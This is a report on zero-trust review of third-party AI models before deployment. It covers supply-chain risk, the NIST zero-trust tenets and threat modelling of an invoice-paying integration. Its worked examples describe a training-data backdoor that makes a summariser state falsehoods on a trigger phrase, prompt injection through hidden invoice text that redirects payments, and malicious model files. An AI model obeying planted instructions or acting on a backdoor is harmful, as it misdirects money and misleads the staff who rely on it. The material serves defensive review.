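# Zero-trust review of third-party AI models before deployment

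## Background: AI models as supplied products, and zero trust in network security

In a zero-trust review of a third-party AI model, an organisation examines a model made by someone else before letting it into its systems. The reviewers look for current evidence about the version on offer, rather than relying on the supplier's reputation or their own approval of an earlier version. They then decide which data and software the model may reach. This practice combines two older lines of work, the supply of AI models as finished products and zero trust. Zero trust is an approach to computer security that decides each access request on current evidence, never on network location or past approval alone.

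The models are mostly large language models, which take in text and produce text. Training a capable one costs more than most organisations can spend, so they integrate a model from outside by connecting it to their own data, software and users. An organisation that does this is a buyer, even if the model is free.

Security agencies have begun to treat such models like any other purchased component. In March 2026, agencies from eight countries, listed in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations*, issued joint advice on the AI supply chain. The edition from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists models among the components an organisation may have to source, along with data, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. NCSC-NZ notes that a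 pre-trained model has benefits but can arrive already compromised.

### What the buyer receives

An open-weight model is one whose weights the buyer can download and run. It arrives as a folder of files:

- The weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how the model responds. A large model has billions of them, and they take up nearly all of the download.
- The configuration is a short text file with the model's dimensions, such as how many layers it has. The loading software needs it to put the weights in their places.
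- The tokenizer splits text into units called tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and gives every token a number, because the model computes only on numbers.
- The chat template arranges a conversation as input. It joins the standing instructions, the user's messages and the earlier replies into one sequence, with markers that show where each begins.
- Some models also come with code, often because their design is too new for the standard loading software. That code runs on the buyer's machine and can do there whatever any other program can.

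The smaller files matter because the same weights can give different answers with a different chat template. A reviewer who examines only the weights has therefore not examined the system that users will interact with. The folder usually lacks the training data, which leaves the reviewer few ways to find out how training produced those weights.

A hosted model runs on the computers of its supplier or another host, and the buyer uses it over a network. The buyer gets an address to send requests to, a name that selects the model, and a contract, but no model files to inspect. The buyer can send inputs and study outputs, but must rely on the host's word for everything else, including whether the name still refers to the same weights as last month. A hosted model can also be open-weight, as when a cloud company runs one for a buyer who would rather not. That buyer could download and inspect the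 weights, but the host still controls the copy that answers its requests.

Hosting also makes models very easy to adopt. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can call a new provider's model with a single request, far faster than any manual process can register it. Citing surveys, the paper adds that security staff do not know about a significant share of the AI systems their organisations run. Bandara and colleagues propose a framework for finding such systems, so they have some interest in the problem being large. Still, a review can only cover the models that somebody submits to it.

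This report distinguishes between models, versions and applications. In everyday use, a model is whatever carries a product name, which suppliers often keep through many releases. A version is one release, consisting of a particular set of weights and the files that go with it. An application is the software a buyer builds around a version, including its instructions, document access, filters and screens. An application may involve more companies than the buyer realizes. Bandara and colleagues describe applications in which one user request passes through five vendors' systems for document search, text generation and logging.

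An agent is a model that can act through software tools. The model only produces text, but the surrounding software reads some of that text as commands, for instance to search a mailbox or change a record. It carries them out and adds the results to the model's next input. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, a law firm's note on advice that US and Australian agencies published in May 2026, describes such systems as ones that reason, plan and act with limited human intervention. US federal agencies are now moving from systems that only answer questions to agents, according to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an opinion piece. American sources may call the same technologies "super intelligence", because an executive order of 29 September 2026 tells federal agencies to use that term instead of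 "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports.

### From the guarded perimeter to zero trust

For a long time, organisations guarded the edge of their network and left the inside largely open. A firewall inspected traffic from the internet, but a person or device that got past it, including an attacker, could reach a broad range of systems without further checks. The title of Kindervag's (2010) report for the research firm Forrester, *No More Chewy Centers*, refers to an industry saying that a network should be like an M&M, hard on the outside and soft on the inside.

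Kindervag's main example was Philip Cummings, who worked in 1999 and 2000 on the help desk of a company that supplied software to American credit bureaus. The job gave him the bureaus' passwords and subscription codes. Criminals offered him $60 for each credit report, and he set up a laptop that downloaded the reports automatically. He left the company in 2000, but the downloads went on until 2002, and neither his employer nor the bureaus noticed. Ford Motor Credit, a customer of one bureau, found the fraud when it reviewed its bills. Kindervag puts the damage at about 30,000 stolen identities and at least $2.7 million. He presents the case as a warning about insiders, but it is equally a warning about suppliers, because the bureaus had let in an outside company's product and staff, and the access continued after it was no longer needed.

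Kindervag proposed dropping the distinction between trusted and untrusted networks and treating all traffic as a threat until someone has checked it. Under his three rules, organizations should secure all access wherever it comes from, strictly limit each user to the access the job requires, and inspect and log all traffic, inside the network as well as at its edge. He rejected "trust but verify" because most security staff trusted without verifying. He also objected to the idea of trusting data, because a packet, the unit in which a network carries data, contains claims about its sender but nothing that shows whether those claims are true or what the sender intends.

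The idea of zero trust is older than the term. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) find it in a US defence strategy called "black core" and in the work of the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 publicised the case against trust based on network location. ISC2's *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025) dates the term to Kindervag's report, while Forrester's *A Look Back At Zero Trust* says he founded the concept in 2009 and summarises it as "Never trust, always verify".

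### The seven tenets

The standard reference is the document by Rose and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in August 2020 as Special Publication 800-207. It defines zero trust as a collection of ideas for reducing uncertainty when an organisation enforces accurate, least-privilege decisions on each request, in a network that it presumes attackers have already entered. Least privilege means giving a component only the access its task requires. "Reducing" is the right word, since the document concedes that nobody can eliminate the uncertainty. Its seven tenets come to this:

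1. Every data source and every computing service counts as a resource to protect. That includes software that other companies run for the organisation and, if it so decides, employees' own devices.
2. The organisation secures all communication, wherever it takes place. A request from inside the office must meet the same requirements as one from outside.
3. Access covers one resource for one session, with least privilege. Permission to use one resource does not automatically open another.
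4. A changing policy decides who gets access. It takes account of who or what is asking, the software and device in use, past behaviour, the time, and any attacks under way.
5. The organisation monitors the condition of everything it owns or lets connect. No device or program is trustworthy by nature, and one with a known weakness may lose its connections.
6. The checks on identity and permission come before access, without exceptions, and they come again during use, for example after a set time or when something odd happens.
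7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its systems and traffic, and uses it to improve its policies.

Rose and colleagues call these tenets an ideal that an organisation may not reach in full. The tenets do not apply to anonymous members of the public, because an organisation cannot impose internal rules on them. GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026) describes an audit of 22 civilian agencies for the US Congress. Almost all had zero-trust plans, but by August 2026 only five had addressed the selected federal guidance in them. Agency officials blamed limited staff and funding, among other things.

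Buyers will also meet suppliers who describe their products as zero trust, which commits those suppliers to less than it seems to. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) describes zero trust as a set of principles, with no technical specification to comply with. Borchert, Howell and colleagues built 19 working examples in the laboratory with products from 24 vendors, and concluded that no single approach suits every organisation. One obstacle they list, which arises well before an organisation chooses any product, is that many organisations lack an adequate inventory of what they own and need to protect.

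### One request, step by step

Rose and colleagues explain zero trust architecture using the example of an airport. Passengers go through one security checkpoint to reach the gates, where everyone is trusted because everyone has passed it. The checkpoint cannot control what happens beyond it. Zero trust therefore moves the checkpoint as close as possible to what it protects, which shrinks the area of assumed trust behind it.

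Three components do the work of the checkpoint. The policy engine makes the decision. The policy administrator carries it out, by setting up or closing the path between requester and resource. The enforcement point stands on that path and allows or blocks each request. In a typical case from the same document, an employee with a company laptop wants to open the human resources database:

A small program on the laptop, one half of the enforcement point, catches the request and forwards it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. The engine checks whether the account has rights to the database, whether the laptop's software is up to date, whether the request meets the database's requirements for access, and whether current threat reports give cause for concern. It may require every condition to hold, or it may add up a weighted score and compare it with a threshold.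 If the engine approves the request, the administrator sends the connection details, such as a session key, to the laptop and to a gateway in front of the database, which is the other half of the enforcement point. The laptop and gateway then connect and exchange encrypted data. The connection ends when the work is done or when the administrator cuts it, for instance because the employee fails a repeat identity check.

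A policy engine that judges each request in isolation will miss an attacker who stays within the employee's normal rights. An engine that keeps a history of requests can raise an alert when someone who usually opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day opens more than 100.

Most installations do less than the phrase "per request" suggests. NIST's *Architecture and Builds*, a companion to the 2025 guide, says that sending every request to the policy engine in real time may cost too much. The enforcement point usually holds a set of rules for what it may let through, and further checks follow only when a policy calls for them. To judge requests, the enforcement point must also see them unencrypted, either at one end of the connection or through a copy from elsewhere. The components that decide access also become targets. Rose and colleagues warn that a compromised policy administrator could allow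 access to resources that the rules would have blocked, so they want every change to its configuration logged and open to audit.

Borchert and colleagues count applications, servers and other non-human entities among those that may request access, which could include an AI model. NIST went further in October 2026 and published ten tenets for AI agents. Under these tenets, each agent has its own identity and its access is minimal and revocable, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

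### Review before deployment

Zero-trust controls rely on somebody having already approved the resources and applications involved. NIST's example of an access request assumes that the organisation has already registered the resource as authorised. Rose and colleagues describe an arrangement in which vetted applications run in sandboxes, compartments sealed off from the rest of the device, and the enforcement point refuses requests from any other program. They add that the organisation must make sure each of those applications is secure, which may take more effort than monitoring devices, but they do not explain there how to vet an application. For an AI model, the review before deployment is that vetting. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* reports that a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture listed vetting AI tools as part of zero trust,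 alongside multifactor authentication and network monitoring.

A review before deployment decides whether one version of a model can be used for one purpose with specified access. Suppose an insurer wants a model to summarise claim letters. The reviewers consider a particular release of an open-weight model for that task, with read access to one folder of letters and no internet connection. They may approve this use, refuse it, or approve it with less access. If the claims department later wants the model to send replies, or the supplier brings out a new release, a separate decision is needed.

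A supplier tests a model's safety for all its customers at once, usually before any of them has built an application, so it cannot have tried the model on the insurer's letters. It also chooses which results to publish. The reviewers can use those results as evidence and ask for more. According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, the agencies behind the March 2026 guidance want buyers to draw on its list of risks when they set questions and requirements for vendors. Bandara and colleagues would go further and replace statements on forms with evidence that machines collect continuously. That is sound when the buyer can take the measurements itself, but with a hosted model it often cannot, and the supplier's written answer may then be the best evidence available.

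Governments also evaluate some models, mainly to learn whether their capabilities could endanger the public, for example by helping someone carry out a cyber attack. The insurer's reviewers should read any such evaluation, but they also need to know about other risks. A model that poses no threat to national security could still copy one claimant's medical details into the summary of another claimant's letter.

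## What it means to apply zero trust to a model

The standard by Rose and colleagues covers access, meaning who or what may use which resource. A model's role in that scheme varies. It arrives as a product for the buyer to examine, and once it runs it is a resource for the buyer to protect. If an application acts on its output, the model is also a component that requests data and actions. The standard's seven tenets cover resources and requests thoroughly but barely address how to examine products, which is the main task in a review before deployment.

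### One model in three roles

The insurer's model for summarising claim letters can be a product, a resource and a requester. As a product, it is a folder of files from outside the insurer, and the reviewers want to know whether the files are safe to open and the summaries will be right. As a resource, it costs money to run and handles medical details, so the insurer wants only claims staff to use it and nobody to replace its files. It is also a requester if the software lets it choose which letters to open, because its output then determines which requests reach the enforcement point. If the software instead gives it one letter at a time in a fixed order, the model makes no requests.

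*Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may be both the interface a person works through and the agent that carries out operations, which undermines traditional access control. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes a related problem, "ambient authority", in which an agent receives all the permissions of its human user, who often has too many already.

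The tenets fit the roles as follows.

| Tenet | Supplied product | Resource | Requester |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everything is a resource | No bearing on quality | Fits: weights are data, a running model is a service | Fits the data and tools it reaches |
| 2. Secure all communication | Protects the download, not its contents | Fits | Fits |
| 3. One resource, one session, least privilege | No counterpart: an approval may last months | Fits | Fits closely |
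| 4. A changing policy decides | The review's result can feed the policy | Fits | Fits, but new input can upset past patterns |
| 5. Monitor condition, trust nothing by nature | Fits in spirit, but the usual signs reveal little | Fits: the buyer can detect altered files | Fits in part: requests are visible, reasons are not |
| 6. Check before access and during use | By analogy: review first, and again after changes | Fits | Fits for identity and permission, not for purpose |
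| 7. Collect information and improve | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The product column is weak because the policy engine judges requests. Rose and colleagues let it consider whether the requesting application is on an approved list and what condition the device's software is in. Those signs are informative for office software, because vendors and researchers publish faults and fixes. But a model's faults lie mostly in how it responds to input, which no patch level reveals, so a buyer could follow every tenet and still run a model that gets one summary in ten wrong.

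In the standard, Rose and colleagues advise organisations choosing a provider of zero-trust components to weigh its security controls, the cost of switching away from it, supply chain risk, performance and stability. This is sensible advice for choosing a model supplier too, but it concerns the company rather than the specific model release. Applying zero trust to a supplied model therefore extends the standard by analogy, and the extension needs its own argument.

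### The argument

It has four premises:

1. A supplier's reputation does not show that this version is safe for this use.
2. A buyer can gather some relevant evidence itself.
3. That evidence covers only the version and the use examined.
4. The buyer should meet the doubt that remains by limiting access.

If all four premises hold, a buyer should examine each version of a model for each use and give it no more access than the findings justify. Each premise needs some qualification, though.

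### Reputation, and a poisoned model with a valid signature

A supplier's reputation is evidence. A large supplier has security staff, customers who would notice faults and a business to lose, so a buyer would be foolish to treat its release like an upload from an unknown account. Zero trust allows for such differences. Rose and colleagues accept that a company's own laptop may deserve more confidence than a stranger's device, because it can carry proof of what it is, but they still want it to pass the checks. Reviewers can likewise use reputation to decide where to look harder. They still have to examine this release, because the supplier earned its reputation with earlier releases and other customers' uses, and because someone can deceive even a careful supplier.

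Suppose an attacker publishes web pages that the supplier of the insurer's model later collects as training data. The pages plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. If a claim letter contains a certain odd phrase, the model's summary will state that all supporting documents are attached. The supplier trains the model, doesn't notice the backdoor and signs the finished files so that anyone can confirm who released them and that they haven't changed since. The insurer downloads the files, and the signature check succeeds because they are exactly what the supplier released.

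Nobody has lied to the insurer, and the supplier may deserve its good reputation. The signature establishes the file's integrity, meaning that it has not changed since it was signed, but the poisoning happened before then. The same check would have exposed an attacker who swapped the files on the download site. The insurer should therefore still check signatures, but it shouldn't record a valid one as a finding about how the model behaves.

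### What a buyer can find out

The insurer can learn something about the model's behaviour by testing it on material that no supplier has. It can run 300 old claim letters through the model and have experienced staff compare the summaries with the originals. If they find no serious errors, the insurer can be fairly confident that the true rate of serious errors is below 1%, because a model that failed on 1% of such letters would get through all 300 without a failure only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). But if the insurer receives 20,000 letters a year, an error rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 200 bad summaries.

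The calculation also assumes that future letters resemble the sample, but an attacker's letter may not. The poisoned model's trigger phrase would almost certainly be missing from 300 ordinary letters, so the model would pass the test with or without the backdoor.

A buyer of a hosted model starts with less information but can still run the same letters through it, so the premise that a buyer can get some evidence still holds. The premise fails for a buyer that can't run any tests. That buyer is left with more doubt, which isn't a reason to rely on reputation, and it must either get access or decline the model.

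### The same weights in two uses

Suppose a company approves an open-weight model to summarise published press releases. Staff read the summaries, and the model has no access to other data or systems. A year later, the accounts department connects the same files, unchanged, to a tool that reads invoices and makes payments. Every check on the files gives the same result as before. The signature is still valid, and the weights are still the ones the reviewers approved.

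The risk has changed anyway. Press releases may be misleading, but their writers had little to gain from misleading this particular model. Anyone who can send an invoice now has a reason to try prompt injection, which means placing text in the input that the model wrongly obeys as an instruction. Ordinary mistakes can also do more harm. If the model misreads one document in 200, summarizing press releases produces an occasional poor summary that a reader may catch. With 1,000 invoice payments a month, the same error rate produces about five wrong payments a month, and the money may be gone before anyone looks.

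The thought experiment mostly supports the premise that evidence covers only the version and use examined, but the premise is slightly too strong. The payment tool uses the same files, so earlier findings about them still hold. If they contained no harmful code last year, they contain none now. Findings about behaviour apply only to the extent that the two uses are similar. A good record with press releases is weak evidence of how the model will handle invoices, and no evidence of how it will respond to people trying to get money out of it.

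A very strict reading of the premise would make approval impossible, since tomorrow's letters will differ from those in the test. Every approval generalises from a sample, so reviewers have to write down what counts as the same use: which data the model receives, who can write that data, what the software does with the output and who checks it. A change in any of these would call for a new decision, even if it is small and easy to miss. *The New Pillars of Zero Trust* (Trent, 2026) gives the example of an agent that summarises customer tickets, which should not automatically inherit the ability to modify them.

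### Limiting access to meet the remaining doubt

Access limits have a great advantage over tests because they work even when nobody knows what is wrong with the model. A payment tool that refuses new payees will do so whether the model is poisoned, deceived or simply wrong. Cloudflare, which sells network security, builds on this idea in *The Agent Access Model*. Much current work tries to make each access decision smarter, while Cloudflare proposes reducing what the agent can do so that there is less to judge. Liu and colleagues apply least privilege to the choice of model, and want each request to go to a model with only the capabilities that request needs. This is less familiar than limiting permissions, but reasonable where a small model does the job, because a model that is poor at writing code is also less useful to an attacker who wants code.

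The premise has its own limits, because a model with no access can't do any work. Rose and colleagues argue more generally that cutting a resource off from the network and allowing access only through a directly connected terminal is disproportionately restrictive for most purposes. An organisation, they say, has to accept some risk to do its job.

More seriously, a model can do harm without exceeding its permitted access. The same paper acknowledges this risk with an attacker who uses an employee's stolen credentials. The poisoned summariser likewise reads only the folder it is allowed to read and writes only the summaries it is supposed to write, but one of them is false. A claims handler who believes that summary may then approve a payment that the model had no power to make.

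Reworked, a publication on workplace technology, describes a case without an attacker. A legitimate user gives an agent a poorly defined instruction, and the agent carries it out across several systems with damaging results, even though every step is authorised. Reworked concludes that "Zero Trust has no answer for that" and blames unclear organisation. That slightly overstates the problem, because a cap on the number of records an agent may change would contain the damage, although the buyer would still have to work out what the instruction should have been.

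The buyer should therefore limit access until it could tolerate the harm that remains possible, and refuse the use if limits that tight would make the model pointless. The security team should not decide alone how much harm is tolerable. Rose and colleagues want the people responsible for the data and the people responsible for the work to jointly set the access requirements for any resource. At the insurer, that means whoever is responsible for claimants' records and whoever runs the claims department.

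### Objections

Taken literally, zero trust is impossible, because every check relies on something, so the name is an exaggeration. The insurer scans a file with a scanner someone else wrote, on a computer someone else built, and an employee reads the result. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an administrator who can configure the policy engine may make unapproved changes or mistakes.

But a buyer can still choose what to rely on and avoid relying on the same thing twice. Suppose two scanners each miss 10% of harmful files. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 1%. If both use the same list of known threats, they will tend to miss the same files, and the second scanner adds almost nothing. For the same reason, a test by the buyer adds more to the supplier's test than a second test by the supplier would. In practice, reviewers can address the objection by recording what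 each finding depends on.

The objection has more force when the checker is itself an AI system, which the buyer must then also review. Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 that an attacker might trick a software agent with security duties into granting wider access, and that such agents may face weaker identity checks than human administrators. ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security staff, accepts the use of AI to help score risks and find excessive permissions, but wants high-impact access decisions to follow documented logic, with audits and human supervision.

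Small buyers cannot verify much about a model, and zero trust doesn't put them in the same position as a bank with its own testing team. But they can withhold access, which is usually easier than testing. A firm with two employees can't search billions of weights for a backdoor, but it can decide not to give the model its bank login. Withholding access also limits what the firm can use the model for. The firm can use other people's evaluations too, as long as it remembers that it is then trusting the evaluators and that they tested for their own purposes.

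Even the inexpensive remedy of limiting a model's permissions depends on software suppliers. A small firm can let a model read invoices but not pay them only if its accounting software offers those permissions separately. InfoQ's *Beyond Zero* (2026), which covers Google's proposals for controlling agents, notes that vendors of online software still need to offer permissions for individual actions. It adds that smaller security teams face hard problems with false alarms, auditing and cost. If a product offers only full access or none, a cautious small buyer will often have to deny the model access.

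The third objection is that "zero trust" is often a sales label. Akamai, which sells security software, titled a section of its *Blueprint for Building a Zero Trust Architecture* "Zero Trust is your answer to AI risk". In the same guide, Akamai complains that vendors have rushed to brand existing products as AI-enabled and left security teams confused about what to buy. Zscaler's press release *Zero Trust for AI Agents* calls zero trust "The Only Model Built for What's Next" in its subtitle. Yet Zscaler also holds that zero trust must catch up with AI agents, according to TechFinitive's *Zscaler*, which then describes a Zscaler product that controls what agents can reach.

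Such material is poor evidence for or against the approach. None of the four premises mentions a product, and buying one doesn't make any of them true. A buyer can check whether the zero-trust label fits by asking the vendor which requests the product can block, what evidence it uses and what happens when that evidence is missing. A product that only records what an agent did may be useful, but it doesn't enforce anything.

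### Claims that zero trust is no longer enough

A more interesting criticism came in 2026 from Valente and Zalewski, Alphabet employees who had promoted zero trust. Their paper is about a successor to BeyondCorp, the zero-trust model that Google made public in 2014. They argue that BeyondCorp assumed that users were human, that actions happened at human speed and that the application was the right boundary for trust. They call these assumptions "no longer sufficient". Agents request data far more often than people do, and Valente and Zalewski describe older infrastructure struggling to authorise tens of millions of machine actions per second.

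The main example is SalesGenie, an agent with permission to read sales reports, which tries to open a highly confidential strategy document. Under the older model, the request goes through because the agent and the employee who prompted it both have valid certificates and permission to read sales reports. Under Beyond Zero, the system also takes into account that the employee handles financial services accounts in one region and has recently been trying to open unrelated material, and that normally only the strategy and finance teams use such documents. It asks the employee to confirm the request and get approval from the team that owns the data. When the employee fails to do so, and a slower analysis finds signs of data theft, the system cuts off access.

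The example is stronger evidence against coarse permissions than against zero trust. A system that followed the third NIST tenet closely would have refused access to the strategy document without reasoning about the employee's motives. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026), written by two Google security executives, describes the proposal as an extension of zero-trust concepts to decisions on every action. It reports that early internal deployments detect abuse of access better, but gives no figures. Google has a commercial interest here because it sells a zero-trust product, which Potti announced in *BeyondCorp Enterprise*. Kane Narraway, a security manager at Canva quoted by InfoQ, calls the paper aspirational and notes that not all the components exist yet.

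Trent's reasons are similar. He argues that the classic pillars of zero trust, such as identity, devices and data, are no longer enough on their own, because agents work at machine speed, hold credentials and often inherit overly broad permissions. He keeps the principles, adds pillars for AI and for secure software development, and recommends Microsoft's assessment tool and workshop, which include those pillars. HashiCorp's *From zero trust to continuous trust*, an undated article from a company that sells software for managing credentials, attributes the difficulty to agents being unpredictable, while older controls suit users and services that follow regular patterns. It too calls for evolving zero trust rather than replacing it. ISACA, which has members who make their living from access reviews, rejects the idea that AI could make zero trust obsolete. It would extend zero trust to third-party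 AI services through limited access, monitoring, regular access reviews and minimal use of data.

The criticism that does apply to the principle itself is that zero trust does not check an agent's purpose. The SANS Institute, which sells security training, observes that a compromised agent can have a valid identity, a trusted device and a normal source address, and so pass every customary check without revealing what it is trying to do. Herbert had made the same case in *Agentic AI breaks zero trust* in October 2025, with an imagined agent that reconciles invoices. It passes every control, yet it creates further agents, gathers sensitive data and leaves access tokens unprotected. Herbert, who works for the identity software company Strata Identity, proposes that zero trust take account of intent and context. Rose and colleagues conceded the same weakness for stolen credentials, but agents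 make it more pressing because an attacker may need only a well-placed sentence to misdirect one.

These writers disagree less than their headlines suggest. None of them wants to go back to trusting whatever is inside the network, but they differ on whether software should try to judge an agent's intent. Valente and Zalewski think it should, on top of fixed rules that always apply, partly because a system without those rules would be hard to verify. Critics quoted by InfoQ reply that access control needs predictable answers and that AI does not give them. Cloudflare's approach of giving the agent less to misuse is easier for a buyer with a small security team to test, since anyone can try a forbidden action and see whether the enforcement point blocks it.

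All these proposals treat the model as a requester. None of them would have caught the insurer's poisoned summariser, which opens only the letters assigned to it and shows no unusual pattern of access. A buyer who installed the most advanced of these systems would still have to examine the model itself.

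## Threat modelling an integration

Tests and access limits take effort, so a buyer has to decide which dangers deserve them. A threat model helps by giving a structured account of what an organisation wants to protect, from whom, and how someone could attack it. *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, describes how Microsoft reviews designs this way to find and correct security problems. It also notes that several methods exist and that there is no well-established way to measure how good a threat model is.

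For a model integration, the work comes down to seven steps:

1. List what the organisation must protect.
2. Draw how data moves through the planned system.
3. Mark the trust boundaries, the points where data or control passes between parts that the organisation trusts differently.
4. Name the possible attackers and what each of them can reach.
5. List the attacks open to them.
6. Rank the attacks, together with any faults that could do similar harm.
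7. Give each one a test, a safeguard or both.

### The invoice example

A company receives 20,000 supplier invoices a month and wants to process them with an open-weight model on its own servers. Conversion software turns each emailed invoice into text and passes it to the model. The model can query the supplier database, which holds every supplier's bank account, agreed prices and past invoices. It then prepares a payment with an account number, an amount and a short message to the payee. A clerk compares the prepared payment with the invoice and releases or rejects it.

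In this example, 100 of the invoices each month, or one in 200, contain hidden instructions. The sender might type them in white text on a white background. The clerk sees an ordinary invoice, but the conversion software extracts all the text, so the model receives the hidden claim that the supplier has changed banks, along with a new account number. The figure of 100 is an assumption made for the arithmetic, not an estimate of how common such invoices are.

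### Assets, data flows and trust boundaries

Microsoft's advice on AI applications recommends identifying assets before considering attacks. These include assets that are easy to forget, such as the integrity of the model's instructions and of the actions that follow from its output. The company integrating the model would list its money, its suppliers' prices and bank details, its servers and the passwords on them, and correct, timely payments. Microsoft also suggests asking what the system must never do. Here, it must never pay into an account that no employee has approved.

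The next step is a data flow diagram. Hernan and colleagues build theirs from processes, data stores, the flows between them, and the people and outside systems at the edges. They also give rules for spotting a bad diagram. Every data store needs a writer and a reader, and data must pass through a program to get from a person to a disk.

Applying these rules to the invoice system adds parts that a hasty sketch from inbox to model to bank would miss. The conversion software sits between the inbox and the model, and it makes the white text visible. The sketch also needs to show who writes to the supplier database, in this case an employee in purchasing. If that employee changes bank details because an email asks for it, a fraudster can redirect payments without involving the model.

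Four flows cross a trust boundary: invoices from strangers, the model's files from a download site, the model's queries to the supplier database, and the payments it prepares. The queries and payments are easy to mistake for internal flows because they never leave the company's own servers. Hernan and colleagues discuss this temptation in their example of a system that collects sales accounts. They would spend less effort on a flow inside a boundary, but still some, because the boundary may be in the wrong place.

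There is a stronger reason to draw a boundary around a language model. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), explains that these models receive instructions and data through the same channel. It compares this to the flaw behind SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. A stranger's sentence in an invoice can therefore influence everything the model does next. The taxonomy suggests treating the model as an untrusted component, so the company should draw the boundary even though it owns the server.

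### The supply chain behind the diagram

The diagram shows what the company runs, but other organisations made most of it. The joint guidance by agencies of eight countries is useful for this part. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) published the first version in October 2025, and seven partner agencies joined it for the revision of March 2026. The guidance divides the AI supply chain into six components, which in the invoice example are:

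- **Data:** the text on which the supplier trained the model.
- **Models:** the folder with the weights and the files that accompany them.
- **Software:** the conversion software, the program that loads the model, and the libraries on which both rely.
- **Infrastructure:** the company's servers and network.
- **Hardware:** the processors that run the model, along with their drivers and firmware.
- **Third-party services:** the site from which the company downloads the model.

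For each risk, the guidance lists a key question, such as how a supplier ensures that nobody has tampered with its training data. For many risks, it also lists the matching entries in NIST's taxonomy.

In one line of its guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to use threat modelling to identify new ways of attack, alongside repeated assessments, a survey of vulnerabilities and an incident plan. The line is in a section on revising risk management, which was added in March 2026 according to the list of changes. The guidance does not explain how to build a threat model, and it leaves organisations to set priorities through their own risk assessment.

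The guidance is about supply, so it offers little on the invoices themselves. It mentions prompt injection as a possible effect of poisoned data and as something monitoring can detect, but does not give it a heading among the risks. A company that used only the guidance's six components as its checklist could examine everything it had bought and still overlook the 100 invoices. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) divides the chain into data, models, applications and infrastructure. The applications category includes the software that the company writes around the model, and the paper warns of hidden instructions in documents that a model consults.

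### Four sources of harm

A wrong payment looks the same on a bank statement whether the cause was a malicious supplier, an honest supplier that had been compromised, a hostile outsider who wrote the invoice, or a fault. But the evidence that could have warned the company is different in each case.

A malicious supplier controls everything in the folder, including the documentation and the signature. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reports the discovery in early 2024 of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. These models exploited a file format that lets code run when someone loads the model. The company can't trust this supplier's test results or assurances, so it has to check who the supplier is, scan the files, and run its own tests on the model.

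An honest supplier that has been compromised tells the truth as far as it knows. Smith and Ingram describe such a case from late 2022, involving PyTorch, a widely used software framework for building models. Attackers uploaded a package to the main public index of Python software under the name "torchtriton", which was also the name of a component that PyTorch's test releases needed. The installation program gave the public index priority by default, so it fetched the attackers' package, which collected user names, system files and the contents of home folders. PyTorch's developers meant no harm, and checking their identity would not have helped.

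If the supplier is honest, the useful evidence is about its procedures. The company can ask how the supplier guards its training data, who can change the weights before release, and where its software components come from. It can also expect a warning if the supplier discovers a break-in, whereas a malicious supplier would never send one. The company needs these answers even if the model has a valid signature, as the insurer's poisoned model showed.

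A hostile outsider attacks the model through its inputs, without touching its files. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that such an attacker may need no hacking skills, only an understanding of which inputs will sway the model. Honest suppliers and intact files do not prevent this attack, so the relevant evidence comes from attacking the complete application with invoices like the attacker's. Open weights make the attack easier to prepare, because the attacker can download the same model and test invoices on it until one works. These tests are imperfect, since the attacker probably does not know the company's own instructions to the model.

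A fault is an error that nobody caused deliberately. For example, the model may read $1,540 as $15,400, perhaps because its training data contained few invoices in that layout. The Australian Signals Directorate lists poor training data as a risk but does not map it to NIST's taxonomy, noting that it is "not an intentional attack". Evidence for faults is the simplest to collect, because the company needs only a sample of its past invoices with known correct answers.

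Results for faults do not carry over to attacks, as with the insurer's 300 ordinary letters. Hernan and colleagues explain that a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening by accident may not matter, but an attacker can create the exact conditions that trigger it.

The sources can also combine. Someone who poisoned the supplier's training data with a trigger phrase would later have to get that phrase into the company's system, and could do so by sending the company an invoice that contains it.

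### What the attack catalogues add

Reviewers who list attacks from memory will list the ones they have read about recently. Catalogues of known attacks help them be more thorough, and three are especially relevant here.

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed it at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to *Taking Maestro in Stride*, an article by the security consultancy Bishop Fox. The letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering (changing something without permission), repudiation (denying having done something), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining more rights than one should have).

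Hernan and colleagues match these threats to the elements of the diagram. Processes are open to all six, for example, while data stores and flows are open to tampering, disclosure and denial of service. For the supplier database, the reviewers would ask whether someone could change a bank account in it, whether the model's queries could expose prices, and whether a flood of queries could stop the database working. The exercise is tedious, but it makes them consider parts of the system that nobody was worried about.

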